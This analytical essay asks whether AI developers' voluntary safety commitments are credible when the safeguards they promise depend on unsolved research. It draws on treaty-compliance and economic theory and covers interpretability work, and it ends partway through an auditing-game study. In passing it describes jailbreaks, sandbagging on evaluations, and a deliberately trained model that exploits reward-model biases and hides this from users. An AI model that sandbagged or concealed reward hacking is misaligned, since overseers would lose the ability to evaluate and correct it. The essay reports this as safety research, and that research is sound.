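# Can AI developers' voluntary safety commitments be relied on when the technology to keep them does not yet exist?

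## What AI developers have promised and which promises need technology that does not exist

A voluntary safety commitment is a public promise that an AI developer makes without being legally required to. Since 2023, the leading AI companies have promised to test their models before release, protect them from theft, publish what they learn about the dangers, and withhold a model if their safeguards are inadequate for its dangers. Much of this takes only staff, money and attention. But the companies also made promises that nobody knew how to keep at the time, and nobody yet knows how to keep some of them. Missing capacity means that the company that made a promise, and perhaps everyone else, cannot yet do what it promised to the standard it promised. Both kinds of promise often appear side by side in the same document, so telling them apart takes some work.

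### The main rounds of promises

On 21 July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight commitments with the Biden administration. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and share what they learned about risks with one another, governments and researchers. They would invest in protecting unreleased model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy of a model. They would let outsiders report vulnerabilities, develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-generated content, and publish their systems' capabilities and limits. They would also give priority to research on societal risks and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies joined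 that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

The commitments gave details about securing model weights but not about release decisions. The longer wording in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* limits access to the weights to people whose job requires it and includes a programme to detect insider threats. Ee and O'Brien (2023) pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies never explained how the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, would affect whether a model was released.

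The next round came closer to answering that. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced commitments from sixteen companies, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024). Each company promised to publish a document before the next summit, in France in early 2025, setting thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable. In the extreme, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below them. The full text, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lets the companies change their approaches as the science develops if they explain the changes publicly. The companies also promised to keep investing in their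 ability to carry out the other commitments, which suggests that they could not yet carry them all out then.

In Seoul, the companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how a developer will test for severe risks and respond to them. Anthropic had already issued the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and has since rewritten it. METR, a research nonprofit that tests models and helped invent this kind of policy, maintains a comparison of the frameworks, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). The December 2025 edition covers twelve companies.

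The most recent promises are in a two-page accord that President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight for their most advanced models. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Trump called it morally binding.

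### If-then commitments and four other terms

Most safety frameworks rest on if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to have stated safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated capability, and to delay development or release if necessary. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) uses the example of a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give him a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer may offer such a model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and may store it only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not release the model, or even keep it, until it can.

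People who disagree about when such a model will arrive, or whether it ever will, can still agree to commitments of this form, because they only have to agree on what should happen if it does. These commitments also help developers plan, since a company that expects the capability in two years knows which safeguards it must build by then. But to keep the commitment, a developer must be able to tell when the model has crossed the capability threshold, put the safeguards in place, and stop if it doesn't have them.

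Evaluations are meant to detect dangerous traits by testing what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Evaluators set the model tasks and read its answers. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, which might let an inspector find a dangerous trait that never showed in the answers.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind's framework includes safety cases among its safeguards against misuse. Under the framework, a model that reaches a threshold for dangerous capabilities can be released externally only after an internal governance body has judged its safety case adequate.

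An escape clause lets a developer drop or loosen a commitment in stated circumstances, usually when competitors do not follow the same commitment. METR's excerpts include a similar provision from Google DeepMind, which recommends a security level for each danger level but may accept lower security if that matches the protection on other models of similar capability. Meta's clause depends on feasibility and cost and does not mention competitors. Meta promises to protect its most dangerous category of model against hacking "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". It can therefore keep that promise without the necessary security if that security does not exist or costs too much.

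### Four kinds of promise

Most of AI developers' promises fall into four kinds, which differ a good deal in what would count as keeping them.

A procedural promise commits a company to take a particular step. The clearest example is the 2023 pledge to test AI systems before release. An outsider with some access can check whether the company took the step.

An outcome promise commits a company to achieving a particular result. In the framework that METR excerpts, xAI says its security is sufficient to stop a motivated thief without state backing from stealing its critical model information. G42, an Emirati company, sets a harder target, requiring security at the top of its scale to withstand concerted theft attempts supported by state programmes. Completing a list of security steps cannot prove that either company has succeeded. A company learns that its security failed when a theft is discovered,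 and a skilled thief may avoid detection.

In a research promise, a company commits to discovering or inventing something by a set time. Magic, which develops coding models, committed to building detailed tests for dangerous capabilities before it deployed frontier models. If its models exceeded certain benchmark scores before the tests were ready, it said it would halt development until they were. Halting is a fallback, which is what a developer does if the promised thing is late. In July 2023, OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning AI systems much smarter than people. Both companies control how much effort they put into the research, but not whether it succeeds.

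A hold-back promise commits a company to wait until a safeguard is ready. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment when it meets a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, until mitigation practices catch up. G42 promises to restrict a model's release if the safeguards against misuse fall short, and to pause its further development if the security falls short. OpenAI's framework, as it stood in December 2025, said the company would halt development at the highest danger level until it had specified adequate safeguards for that level. OpenAI therefore had neither those safeguards nor a settled account of what they would be.

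Promises to hold back a model are unusual in that keeping them requires no new technology, since any company can choose not to release a model. But a company may not know when it should hold one back, so these promises depend on evaluations as much as promises to test do.

### Four states of capacity

The same promises look different when sorted by whether the means to keep them exist.

Developers can keep some promises with existing technology. They can restrict access to weights, pay outsiders to find bugs, hire red-teamers and publish a model's known limits. Failures to keep these promises come from a lack of will or organisation, and they do happen. Publishing a safety framework requires no research, yet METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated index, lists six signatories of the Seoul commitments that had not published one when METR compiled it: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral,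 the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

Developers can keep other promises with known engineering, given time and money, such as protecting model weights against ordinary criminals. Amazon encrypts its model data and requires staff to log in with hardware tokens. For models it rates high-risk, Microsoft aims to stop most cybercrime groups and insiders with encryption, layered defences and mock attacks by outside teams. For critical-risk models, it foresees tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the networks that hold the weights. The parts of such a system exist, but Microsoft concedes that security practices need further work before they can protect critical-risk models.

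Other promises depend on unsolved research. Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but users find patterns of dialogue, called jailbreaks, that get round the refusal. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment described making a model refuse reliably, without refusing nearly everything, as an open problem with no guarantee of a solution within any particular timeframe. Developers have since added safeguards that make misuse harder, such as filters on inputs and outputs and monitoring of accounts. But Google DeepMind's safeguards include detecting and patching jailbreaks, which implies that it expects some to succeed. G42 nevertheless states that, at only the second of its four levels, even a determined user should be unable to get weapons advice reliably.

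Tests that a model might deliberately fail belong in the same category. OpenAI says it wants more work on sandbagging, in which a model performs differently under evaluation than in real use. Sandbagging would undermine the validity of the tests.

Companies sometimes narrow a promise to what they can do. Ee and O'Brien noticed that the public summary of the 2023 commitments included telling users when content is AI-generated, but the detailed statement covered only sound and images. Text is technically difficult to watermark, though they could not tell whether that was why it was left out.

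No single company can fulfill the last group of promises alone. Google DeepMind recommends Security Level 4, a standard aimed at state-backed thieves, for models that could fully automate the work of its AI researchers, and says the frontier AI field as a whole must adopt it. This makes sense because a state that cannot steal the weights from one developer may steal a comparable model from another, and the first developer's spending on security will not have prevented the harm. G42 uses its own scale, which may not match Google DeepMind's exactly. Even so, G42's corporate policy includes a degree of protection that Google DeepMind, a much larger company, treats as a task for the whole field.

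### Testing before release, and what it cannot settle

In the 2023 commitments, the promise to test appears under the heading "Ensuring Products are Safe Before Introducing Them to the Public", but it commits developers to carrying out a procedure rather than to achieving the safety that the heading describes.

The companies largely carried out the red-teaming they had promised. For MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024), reporters asked all seven what they had done. Inflection declined to comment, and the other six described red-teaming by their own staff and by outsiders. Anthropic, for instance, had tested Claude 3.5 with the British government's AI Safety Institute before launch. The magazine graded this commitment "Good". Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who reviewed the answers, was less satisfied because the companies had reported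 what they did, and he wanted evidence that it reduced the risks.

Such evidence was hard to get even for a company that wanted it. When the commitments appeared, Caleb Withers, writing for the Washington think tank CNAS (2023), observed that there was no straightforward way to identify the full extent of a system's dangerous capabilities. For example, nobody can run the experiment that would settle whether a model can turn a novice into a weapon-maker. Evaluators would have to give novices the model and some basic equipment, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group working without the model. A laboratory version with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen is possible, but it is slow and expensive, so evaluators mostly use far easier tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry.

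A model that answers the easy test's questions worse than a person working without AI is unlikely to replace an expert adviser. But a high score does not establish that a model could steer a real project through its practical difficulties, and the model may even be reciting answers from its training data. A low score is reassuring only if the testers drew out the best the model could do, since a different prompt, further training or better tools might improve its performance. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on the capabilities that may emerge later.

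Developers can partly allow for uncertainty in their tests by strengthening safeguards when results suggest that a model is near a threshold, instead of waiting for proof that it has crossed it. This makes the procedure more useful, but a company could still run every test it promised, in good faith, and release a model without knowing whether it is safe.

### Promises that depend on a partner

A partner's promise is one the developer cannot keep alone because it depends on an outside evaluator, a government institute, a cloud host or another developer. Either the developer or the partner may lack the capacity to keep it.

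At the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) recounts a Politico report from the following April that three of them had yet to give the British institute the agreed access. Even when a developer provides access, the institute can have too little time to test. An American executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days with a model before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). A month is enough for automated question sets but probably too short for a laboratory study with human participants.

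For private evaluators, the difficulty is more often the method of testing. The companies that signed the September 2026 accord agreed to have an outside auditor or evaluator check their controls, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method. A company can therefore keep its promise to undergo an audit even if the auditor lacks the means to find the problems that matter.

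Developers often run their models on another company's machines. In the version of its policy in force in December 2025, Anthropic promised to document how its models would meet its security and misuse standards even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. Anthropic can write that document by itself, but whether the safeguards work depends partly on the host's engineers, who made no such promise to the public.

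## Why a sincere promise can still be unreliable

A developer can break a safety promise because it no longer wants to keep it, or because it was never able to. In either case, outsiders see a model in use without the promised safeguard. Economists have a well-developed account of how the will to keep a promise fades. For inability, the best source is a long-running debate among scholars of international treaties about whether states break their commitments because they can't keep them or because nobody makes them.

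### Promises that stop being worth keeping

The economist Thomas Schelling, who made commitment a subject of its own, recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* his idea that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". An army that burns the bridges behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy has nothing to gain by trying to frighten it into retreating. If the army only announced that it didn't intend to retreat, it would still be able to.

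A developer that publishes a safety framework can still back out of its commitments. It can publish a looser version the next year, or, if the framework contains an escape clause, it may be able to back out without changing the text.

Even a well-meaning developer can't be trusted to stick to its plan. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed why good intentions are not enough. Economists call the problem time inconsistency, and one of the paper's examples is a flood plain. Suppose the best outcome for society is that nobody builds houses there, and the government announces that it will build no dams or levees to protect any. If people believed this, they would live elsewhere. But they know that once the houses are standing, protecting them will be the sensible thing to do. So they build, and the army's engineers then put up the dams. The government need not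 have lied, since at each moment it did what was best in the circumstances.

The mathematics shows what goes missing. Take two periods, with government policies π₁ and π₂, citizens' decisions x₁ and x₂, and a measure S of how well society does. The citizens' first decision x₁ depends partly on the policy they expect in the second period. A government that waits until then to choose π₂ treats x₁ as fixed, and picks the π₂ at which

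∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

where X₁ and X₂ are the rules by which citizens respond to policy. A government that chose the best plan at the outset would add another term to the left-hand side:

∂X₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁]

This term is the value of what people do in the first period because of the policy they expect in the second. By the second period they have already done it, so the government no longer has a reason to count it. The two choices agree only if the term is zero, either because expectations don't affect first-period decisions or because those decisions don't affect the outcome.

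For a developer that promises to hold back a dangerous model, x₁ is what other people do because of the promise. For example, a legislator decides not to propose a law, a researcher takes a job at the company, and a rival adopts a similar policy. By the time the model is finished, these decisions have already been made. The developer then weighs only the future gains and losses from releasing the model, and it may honestly conclude that release is best.

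Kydland and Prescott were careful to say that the problem arises without short-sightedness, since the government in their model considers the whole future each time it decides. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that, surprisingly, it arises even in a society of identical households, whose interests don't clash. A company whose managers all care about safety, and agree about what it requires, can therefore still abandon its plan.

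The paper that accompanied Kydland and Prescott's Nobel Prize (2004) finds the same problem in many policy decisions, including tax rates and monetary policy. In their model of inflation, a government can reduce unemployment only by letting prices rise faster than people expect. People see this temptation and expect higher inflation from the start. Inflation rises, but unemployment is no lower than if the government had been made to keep prices stable, so its freedom to choose has made everyone worse off. A developer that fully intends to hold back dangerous models has a similar reason to want someone else to enforce its promise, because otherwise a sceptical public will discount it along with everyone else's.

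The remedies in these examples remove the later choice. A law can forbid building on the flood plain. Patent law works similarly. Once an invention exists, letting everybody copy it would be efficient, but hardly anyone proposes this because people would then have less reason to invent.

All of these examples involve promises that can be kept. The government can choose whether to build the dams and whether to grant a patent. Time inconsistency therefore helps explain why a developer might release a model it had promised to hold back, but it has nothing to do with whether a promised safeguard will exist.

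### Do states break treaties because they can't keep them or because nobody makes them?

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argued that states seldom break treaties deliberately. They admitted that neither this view nor the opposing one, that states keep their word only when it suits them, can be proved statistically. They assumed a general tendency to comply because they found that assumption more useful for improving treaties, and they offered three other explanations for breaches: unclear wording, limited capacity and the time it takes to change a society or an economy.

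Their discussion of capacity begins with the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater. Every state, however poor or badly organised, can refrain from such a test, but a duty to act requires the means to carry it out. The Soviet Union could probably have destroyed the nuclear weapons it agreed to destroy under the START treaty, but it then broke up, and some of its successor states may have lacked the knowledge or money to do so. Similarly, an AI developer can keep a promise to hold back a model simply by not releasing it, but may be unable to supply a safeguard it has promised.

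A state may also depend on people who never signed the treaty. A government that promises to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30% has to change what power companies and drivers do, which requires laws, inspectors, money and technical judgment. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, required its members to report how much they consumed of the chemicals that damage it. Four years after the signing, only about half had reported fully. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries that could not comply without technical help. Wealthy states can also fail to control companies. Iraq's nuclear weapons programme obtained supplies from companies in the United States and West Germany, which had about as much will and ability to control such exports as any country.

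Unclear wording makes it hard to say whether anyone has broken a promise. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from its border, which was arguably still the edge. The United States didn't react, and some observers thought this encouraged the Soviet Union to build the next one about 700 kilometres from the border, which it eventually admitted was a breach.

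To assess compliance with the same treaty, the Reagan administration set up a legal unit that checked each test of its space-based missile defence against detailed internal rules. The unit applied the rules conscientiously, but they were secret, and Chayes and Chayes doubted that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on that basis. A developer that uses its own criteria to judge whether its model has crossed a capability threshold asks the public for similar trust, while under commercial pressure to find that the model hasn't.

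Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states mostly comply with treaties but thought we could learn very little from this. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the school orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts the mistakes, and finds few in either. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier pieces. States similarly choose what to commit to, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to be broken all the time.

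Downs and colleagues therefore proposed judging a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They modelled two countries that each start with tariffs of 100%. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more by cheating while the other keeps its word, and the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating as the cuts get deeper. Each country keeps its word because the other would respond to cheating by raising its own tariffs again. In their example, two periods of this punishment are enough to sustain a cut of 5%, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

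Their cases support this. The SALT II agreement on nuclear weapons let both sides carry out much of the expansion they were already planning, so they had to give up little to comply. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s demanded far more, and all its parties cheated. Japan's battleship *Yamato* was 95% heavier than announced, which neither a misread clause nor an inability to build a smaller ship could explain. Capacity did play some part in breaches of fishing quotas, since monitoring catches is expensive. But the worst offenders were often rich countries that could have paid for monitoring if they had thought it worthwhile.

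Both camps cite the rules on oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 to 1978, the rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but tankers discharged three to thirty times the legal amount. Regulators then required separate tanks for ballast water. Compliance was almost perfect, although the tanks were expensive and reduced the space for cargo. One explanation is that an inspector can see a tank in port far more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean. Downs and colleagues gave much of the credit to the power to detain ships, as detention cost an operator about $20,000 a day. Both explanations are plausible, and the new rule had the further advantage that shipowners could buy what it required.

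Downs and colleagues give a good reason not to be too impressed that AI companies kept their promise to red-team their models, since serious developers would probably have done much of that testing anyway. But their argument also implies that companies should avoid making promises they don't expect to keep, and AI developers promised several things that nobody knew how to do. They may have honestly expected the research to succeed. The same companies could easily have also noticed that the deadline was years away and that no one could fine them for missing it.

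Treaties are also firmer than voluntary commitments. They bind states in law, and a state that suffers from a breach can often retaliate in kind, while the public has no promise of its own to withdraw when a developer breaks one. This makes weak enforcement a more serious worry for promises a developer is able to keep than it is for treaties. For promises that depend on unsolved research, Chayes and Chayes seem closer to the truth, because no punishment can produce a missing safeguard on the day it is due. Pressure applied years earlier might have sped up the research, but once the safeguard is due, only the fallback can still be enforced.

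### A simple model of protection

A short formula can keep ability and will apart. Let c be the chance that the promised safeguard works by the time a dangerous model is ready. Let f be the chance that the developer then uses it, and h the chance that it holds the model back if the safeguard is missing. The chance that the public is protected is

Protection = c·f + (1 − c)·h

Both f and h depend on the developer's will, but f involves using a safeguard that already works, which may mean giving up only a little speed or convenience. h involves holding back a model, which means giving up the launch itself, perhaps while competitors go ahead with theirs. A company could therefore have a high f and a low h even if it was always sincere about the safeguard.

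The example below uses invented numbers. It starts with a developer that would almost certainly use a working safeguard (f = 0.9) but would probably release the model without one (h = 0.2).

| | Safeguard unlikely in time (c = 0.3) | Safeguard likely in time (c = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: f = 0.9, h = 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Developer certain to use the safeguard: f = 1 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
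| Stronger fallback: h = 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

When the safeguard is unlikely to arrive, perfect sincerity about using it raises protection by only three points, from 0.41 to 0.44, because there is usually no safeguard to use. A better fallback raises protection by 28 points. When the safeguard is likely to arrive, sincerity helps more, adding nine points while the better fallback adds four. The two improvements are worth the same at c = 0.8. For promises that rest on unsolved research, it is therefore more useful to ask what the developer will do without the safeguard than how sincere the promise is.

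The formula's most serious omission is that c depends on how fast safety research moves relative to capabilities research, since the safeguard has to work by the time the dangerous model exists. If capabilities advance faster than safety research, c falls even if safety researchers are making good progress. With the other starting values unchanged, a drop in c from 0.3 to 0.1 reduces protection from 0.41 to 0.27. Fast progress may also weaken the fallback by reducing h, because a developer has more to lose by waiting when its competitors are close behind.

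In the formula, h also depends on whether a developer knows when it should hold back a model, and it may not know. Suppose it would hold back 60% of the time if it knew, but has only an even chance of finding out. Then h is 0.3 and protection at c = 0.3 is 0.48, well below the 0.69 in the table.

Relying on partners lowers c further. If a developer's half of a safeguard has a 90% chance of being ready, its cloud host's half has a 60% chance, and the two are independent, the whole safeguard has a 54% chance of being ready. The formula also covers only one developer. If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model, the public gains much less from the first developer's restraint.

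### What a missed promise reveals about sincerity

Concern for its reputation might still lead a developer to keep promises that nobody can enforce. This works only if people can infer something about the developer from what it delivers, and that inference is much weaker when the technology needed to keep the promise does not yet exist.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows by how much. Suppose people think it equally likely that a developer is sincere or insincere. The promise is hard: sincere developers deliver on time in 30% of cases and insincere ones in 5%. The developer misses its deadline. Sincere developers miss 70% of the time and insincere ones 95%, so the chance that this one is sincere is now

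0.70 / (0.70 + 0.95) = 0.42

It has fallen only from 50% to 42%. Now take an easy promise, which sincere developers keep 95% of the time and insincere ones 20%. After a miss, the chance of sincerity is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.80) = 0.06

These figures are also invented, but the pattern is general. When almost everyone fails, failure is weak evidence about whether a company was sincere, so an insincere company can make an ambitious promise and lose very little when it fails. Even after three missed promises in a row with independent causes, there would still be a 29% chance that the developer in the hard case was sincere. In practice the causes are often shared, because one unsolved problem can delay several promises, and the extra misses are then even weaker evidence.

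A developer that delivers on the hard promise has an 86% chance of being sincere, slightly more than the 83% for one that delivers on the easy promise. A developer that lacks the capacity to keep its promise is therefore still rewarded for success but avoids most of the penalty for failure.

Outsiders therefore also learn more from promises that any company could keep. A promise to hold back a model is easy to keep, at least technically, so a clear breach should seriously damage a developer's reputation if people hear of it. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai observes that scholars have relied heavily on the idea that international institutions supply information about who complies, but have made little effort to specify how. The arrangements vary widely. The body that oversees the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, for example, sends inspectors both routinely and for special investigations.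 If a developer is the only source of information about its safeguards, its reputation may survive failures that an inspector would have found.

Software companies have a long record of promising products well before they can ship them. Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) studied 123 important software products announced in advance between 1985 and 1995, and found that 47% were more than three months late. A late product could mean either a bluff or an honest delay, so they worked out when a company would gain from bluffing, chiefly by scaring competitors away from a market, and looked for signs of this in the data. They concluded that some companies had probably bluffed.

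Later models help explain why such bluffs can work. In *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware*, an established company may falsely announce a product to discourage a rival from developing the same thing. Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2010), in *Vaporware*, treat announcements as cheap talk, meaning statements that cost nothing to make, and show that a company's concern for its reputation can make them partly informative. An AI developer could similarly use a safety promise to suggest to a legislature that a law is unnecessary because the industry will soon have the problem under control. Nothing in the software record shows that any developer has done this, but the record does suggest that honest delays and deliberate bluffs can occur in the same industry, and that a list of missed dates is not enough to tell them apart.

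Software companies at least have a strong reason to deliver eventually. Hendricks and Singhal (1997) found that announcing a delay reduced market value by 5.25% on average among 101 companies that missed deadlines for new products. A late product also earns nothing until it ships, whereas an AI developer whose safeguard is late can still sell the model unless it keeps its promise to wait.

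## Promised interpretability and alignment research

Two of the best-known research promises in AI have deadlines. In July 2023, OpenAI set out to discover within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In April 2025, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company wanted interpretability to detect most problems in a model by 2027. Neither deadline has passed, but OpenAI disbanded the team working on its goal after ten months, and researchers now have a fair amount of evidence about how well interpretability finds hidden flaws.

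### What OpenAI and Amodei promised

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI wrote that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. This was a commitment the company could keep by assigning computing power it already controlled. Solving the problem in four years was a goal, which OpenAI called incredibly ambitious and "not guaranteed to succeed", though it was optimistic.

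OpenAI also said it would count the problem as solved only if its evidence and arguments convinced the machine learning and safety communities. This standard is demanding, and outsiders could apply it. But OpenAI didn't say what it would do with its models if the four years passed without a solution. It said only that it hoped its findings would help everyone plan.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei also called his date a goal. The goal is that, by 2027, "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He separately said he would bet strongly on a more ambitious tool, an "MRI for AI" that could diagnose problems even in very advanced models, arriving within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. The essay doesn't define "reliably", "most" or "problems", so Anthropic and its critics could look at the same results at the end of 2027 and disagree about whether the company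 had reached the goal.

Amodei expected very powerful AI, which he likened to a country of geniuses in a data centre, as early as 2026 or 2027. By his own estimates, the dangerous systems might arrive several years before the interpretability "MRI". He found it basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. He proposed more research, rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and export controls on chips, which might give democracies a lead of a year or two to use for interpretability work. He did not promise that Anthropic would hold back a model until the tools were ready.

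### What became of OpenAI's team

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike said publicly that his researchers had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its research groups.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that it never received anything close to the promised 20%, only an ordinary budget that the company reassessed every quarter. One of them said nobody had ever explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

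Even on a generous reading of the pledge, the team's share of OpenAI's computing power would shrink quickly as the company grew. If the total doubled every year, a rate chosen only for illustration, and the team could use 20% of the July 2023 amount each year, its share would fall from 20% in the first year to 2.5% in the fourth. If the team could use 5% of the July 2023 amount each year, its share would fall to 0.6% in the fourth.

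The wording leaves OpenAI some defence. It dedicated the computing power to the problem rather than to this one team, and said it expected many teams to contribute, so work elsewhere in the company might count. And if it had planned to provide most of the computing power in the fourth year, it hadn't yet broken the promise in May 2024. Only OpenAI has the figures that would show whether either defence holds.

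Still, unsolved research can't explain a failure to provide computers that OpenAI already had. If Fortune's sources are right, that failure reflects much worse on OpenAI's intentions than not solving superintelligence alignment by July 2027 would.

### What a detector must do before a release can depend on it

Amodei hopes developers will eventually be able to give a leading model a "brain scan" that would probably find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that users could exploit. Developers would then train the model further to fix these problems and scan it again, much as a doctor scans a patient before and after treatment.

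A developer could base a release decision on such a scan only if it found flaws that nobody had described in advance, missed very few, and worked as well on the new model as on the models that researchers used to develop the scan. It would also have to raise few false alarms, or no model would pass.

Researchers can estimate how much a detector misses by planting flaws in models and counting how many it finds. Suppose it finds 20 out of 20. That looks perfect, but a detector that finds each flaw with probability p will find all 20 with probability p²⁰. To get the lowest detection rate that is compatible with this result at 95% confidence, set

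p²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.86

A detector that misses one flaw in seven would find all 20 flaws in a test about one time in twenty. A score of 19 out of 20 would support a detection rate of only 78%. Supporting a rate of 95% takes 59 successes out of 59, and supporting 99% takes 299 out of 299. If a model has ten unrelated flaws and the detector finds each with a probability of 86%, it has only a 22% chance of finding them all.

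These figures apply only to flaws like the planted ones. A flaw that researchers trained into a model over a few days might leave clearer traces than one that developed by accident over months of training, and planting more flaws of the same kind won't show whether it does. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a serious flaw, and a detector with an 86% detection rate and no false alarms finds nothing. The chance of a flaw falls to 1.5% if the detection rate holds for that kind of flaw, but stays at 10% if the detector always misses that kind. The developer cannot tell from the scan which figure applies.

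### Sparse autoencoders

Much of Amodei's optimism rests on a method that addresses the difficulty of interpreting individual artificial neurons. A language model turns each word or word fragment into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list at each of its layers. Researchers hoped to learn what each neuron responds to. They succeeded for a few, but most neurons responded to an incoherent mixture of concepts.

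The cause is superposition. A model can store more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as a combination of neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart. The first neuron is part of all three representations, so its activity alone doesn't identify any of the concepts.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate and much simpler network that tries to undo the mixing:

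1. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record its activations at one layer. Call one such list x.
2. An encoder converts x into a much longer list, f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry in f is a feature.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild the original list from the features: x̂ = W₂f + b₂.
4. Training adjusts the weights W and b to make ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁ as small as possible. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises having a lot of feature activity, so the network learns to describe each x with only a few features.
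5. Researchers, or another AI model, read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label.
6. To check the label, researchers can turn the feature up and watch what the model does. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, its model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, including one for hedging or hesitating. But Amodei believes even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of the concepts in Sonnet, and the rest could include one for deceiving users.

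In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that linear probes had done better than sparse autoencoders at recognising harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training examples. To make a probe, researchers collect examples with and without some property, then fit a weighted sum of the model's activations that separates them. After this result, the team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, later told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple, boring and effective.

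A probe needs labelled examples, however, so its makers must already know what they are looking for. Probes can therefore be good at spotting requests for weapons advice, but they are poorly suited to finding a flaw that nobody has thought of. DeepMind tested for a known property, which gave the probes an advantage they would lack in a search for unknown flaws. The result is stronger evidence against using sparse autoencoders as everyday monitors than against using them to explore a model.

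In December 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) described a wider change of direction. Nanda's team had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer models and now chose problems on which it could measure success with existing models. In one example, Anthropic researchers studied how Claude Sonnet recognised that it was being tested, and simply steering the model's activations worked better than more complex methods.

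### Auditing games

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to a real inspection in March 2025. They taught a model that the systems scoring its answers during training have certain biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate or for recommendations of bottled water. The model learned to satisfy these biases and to hide from users that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this.

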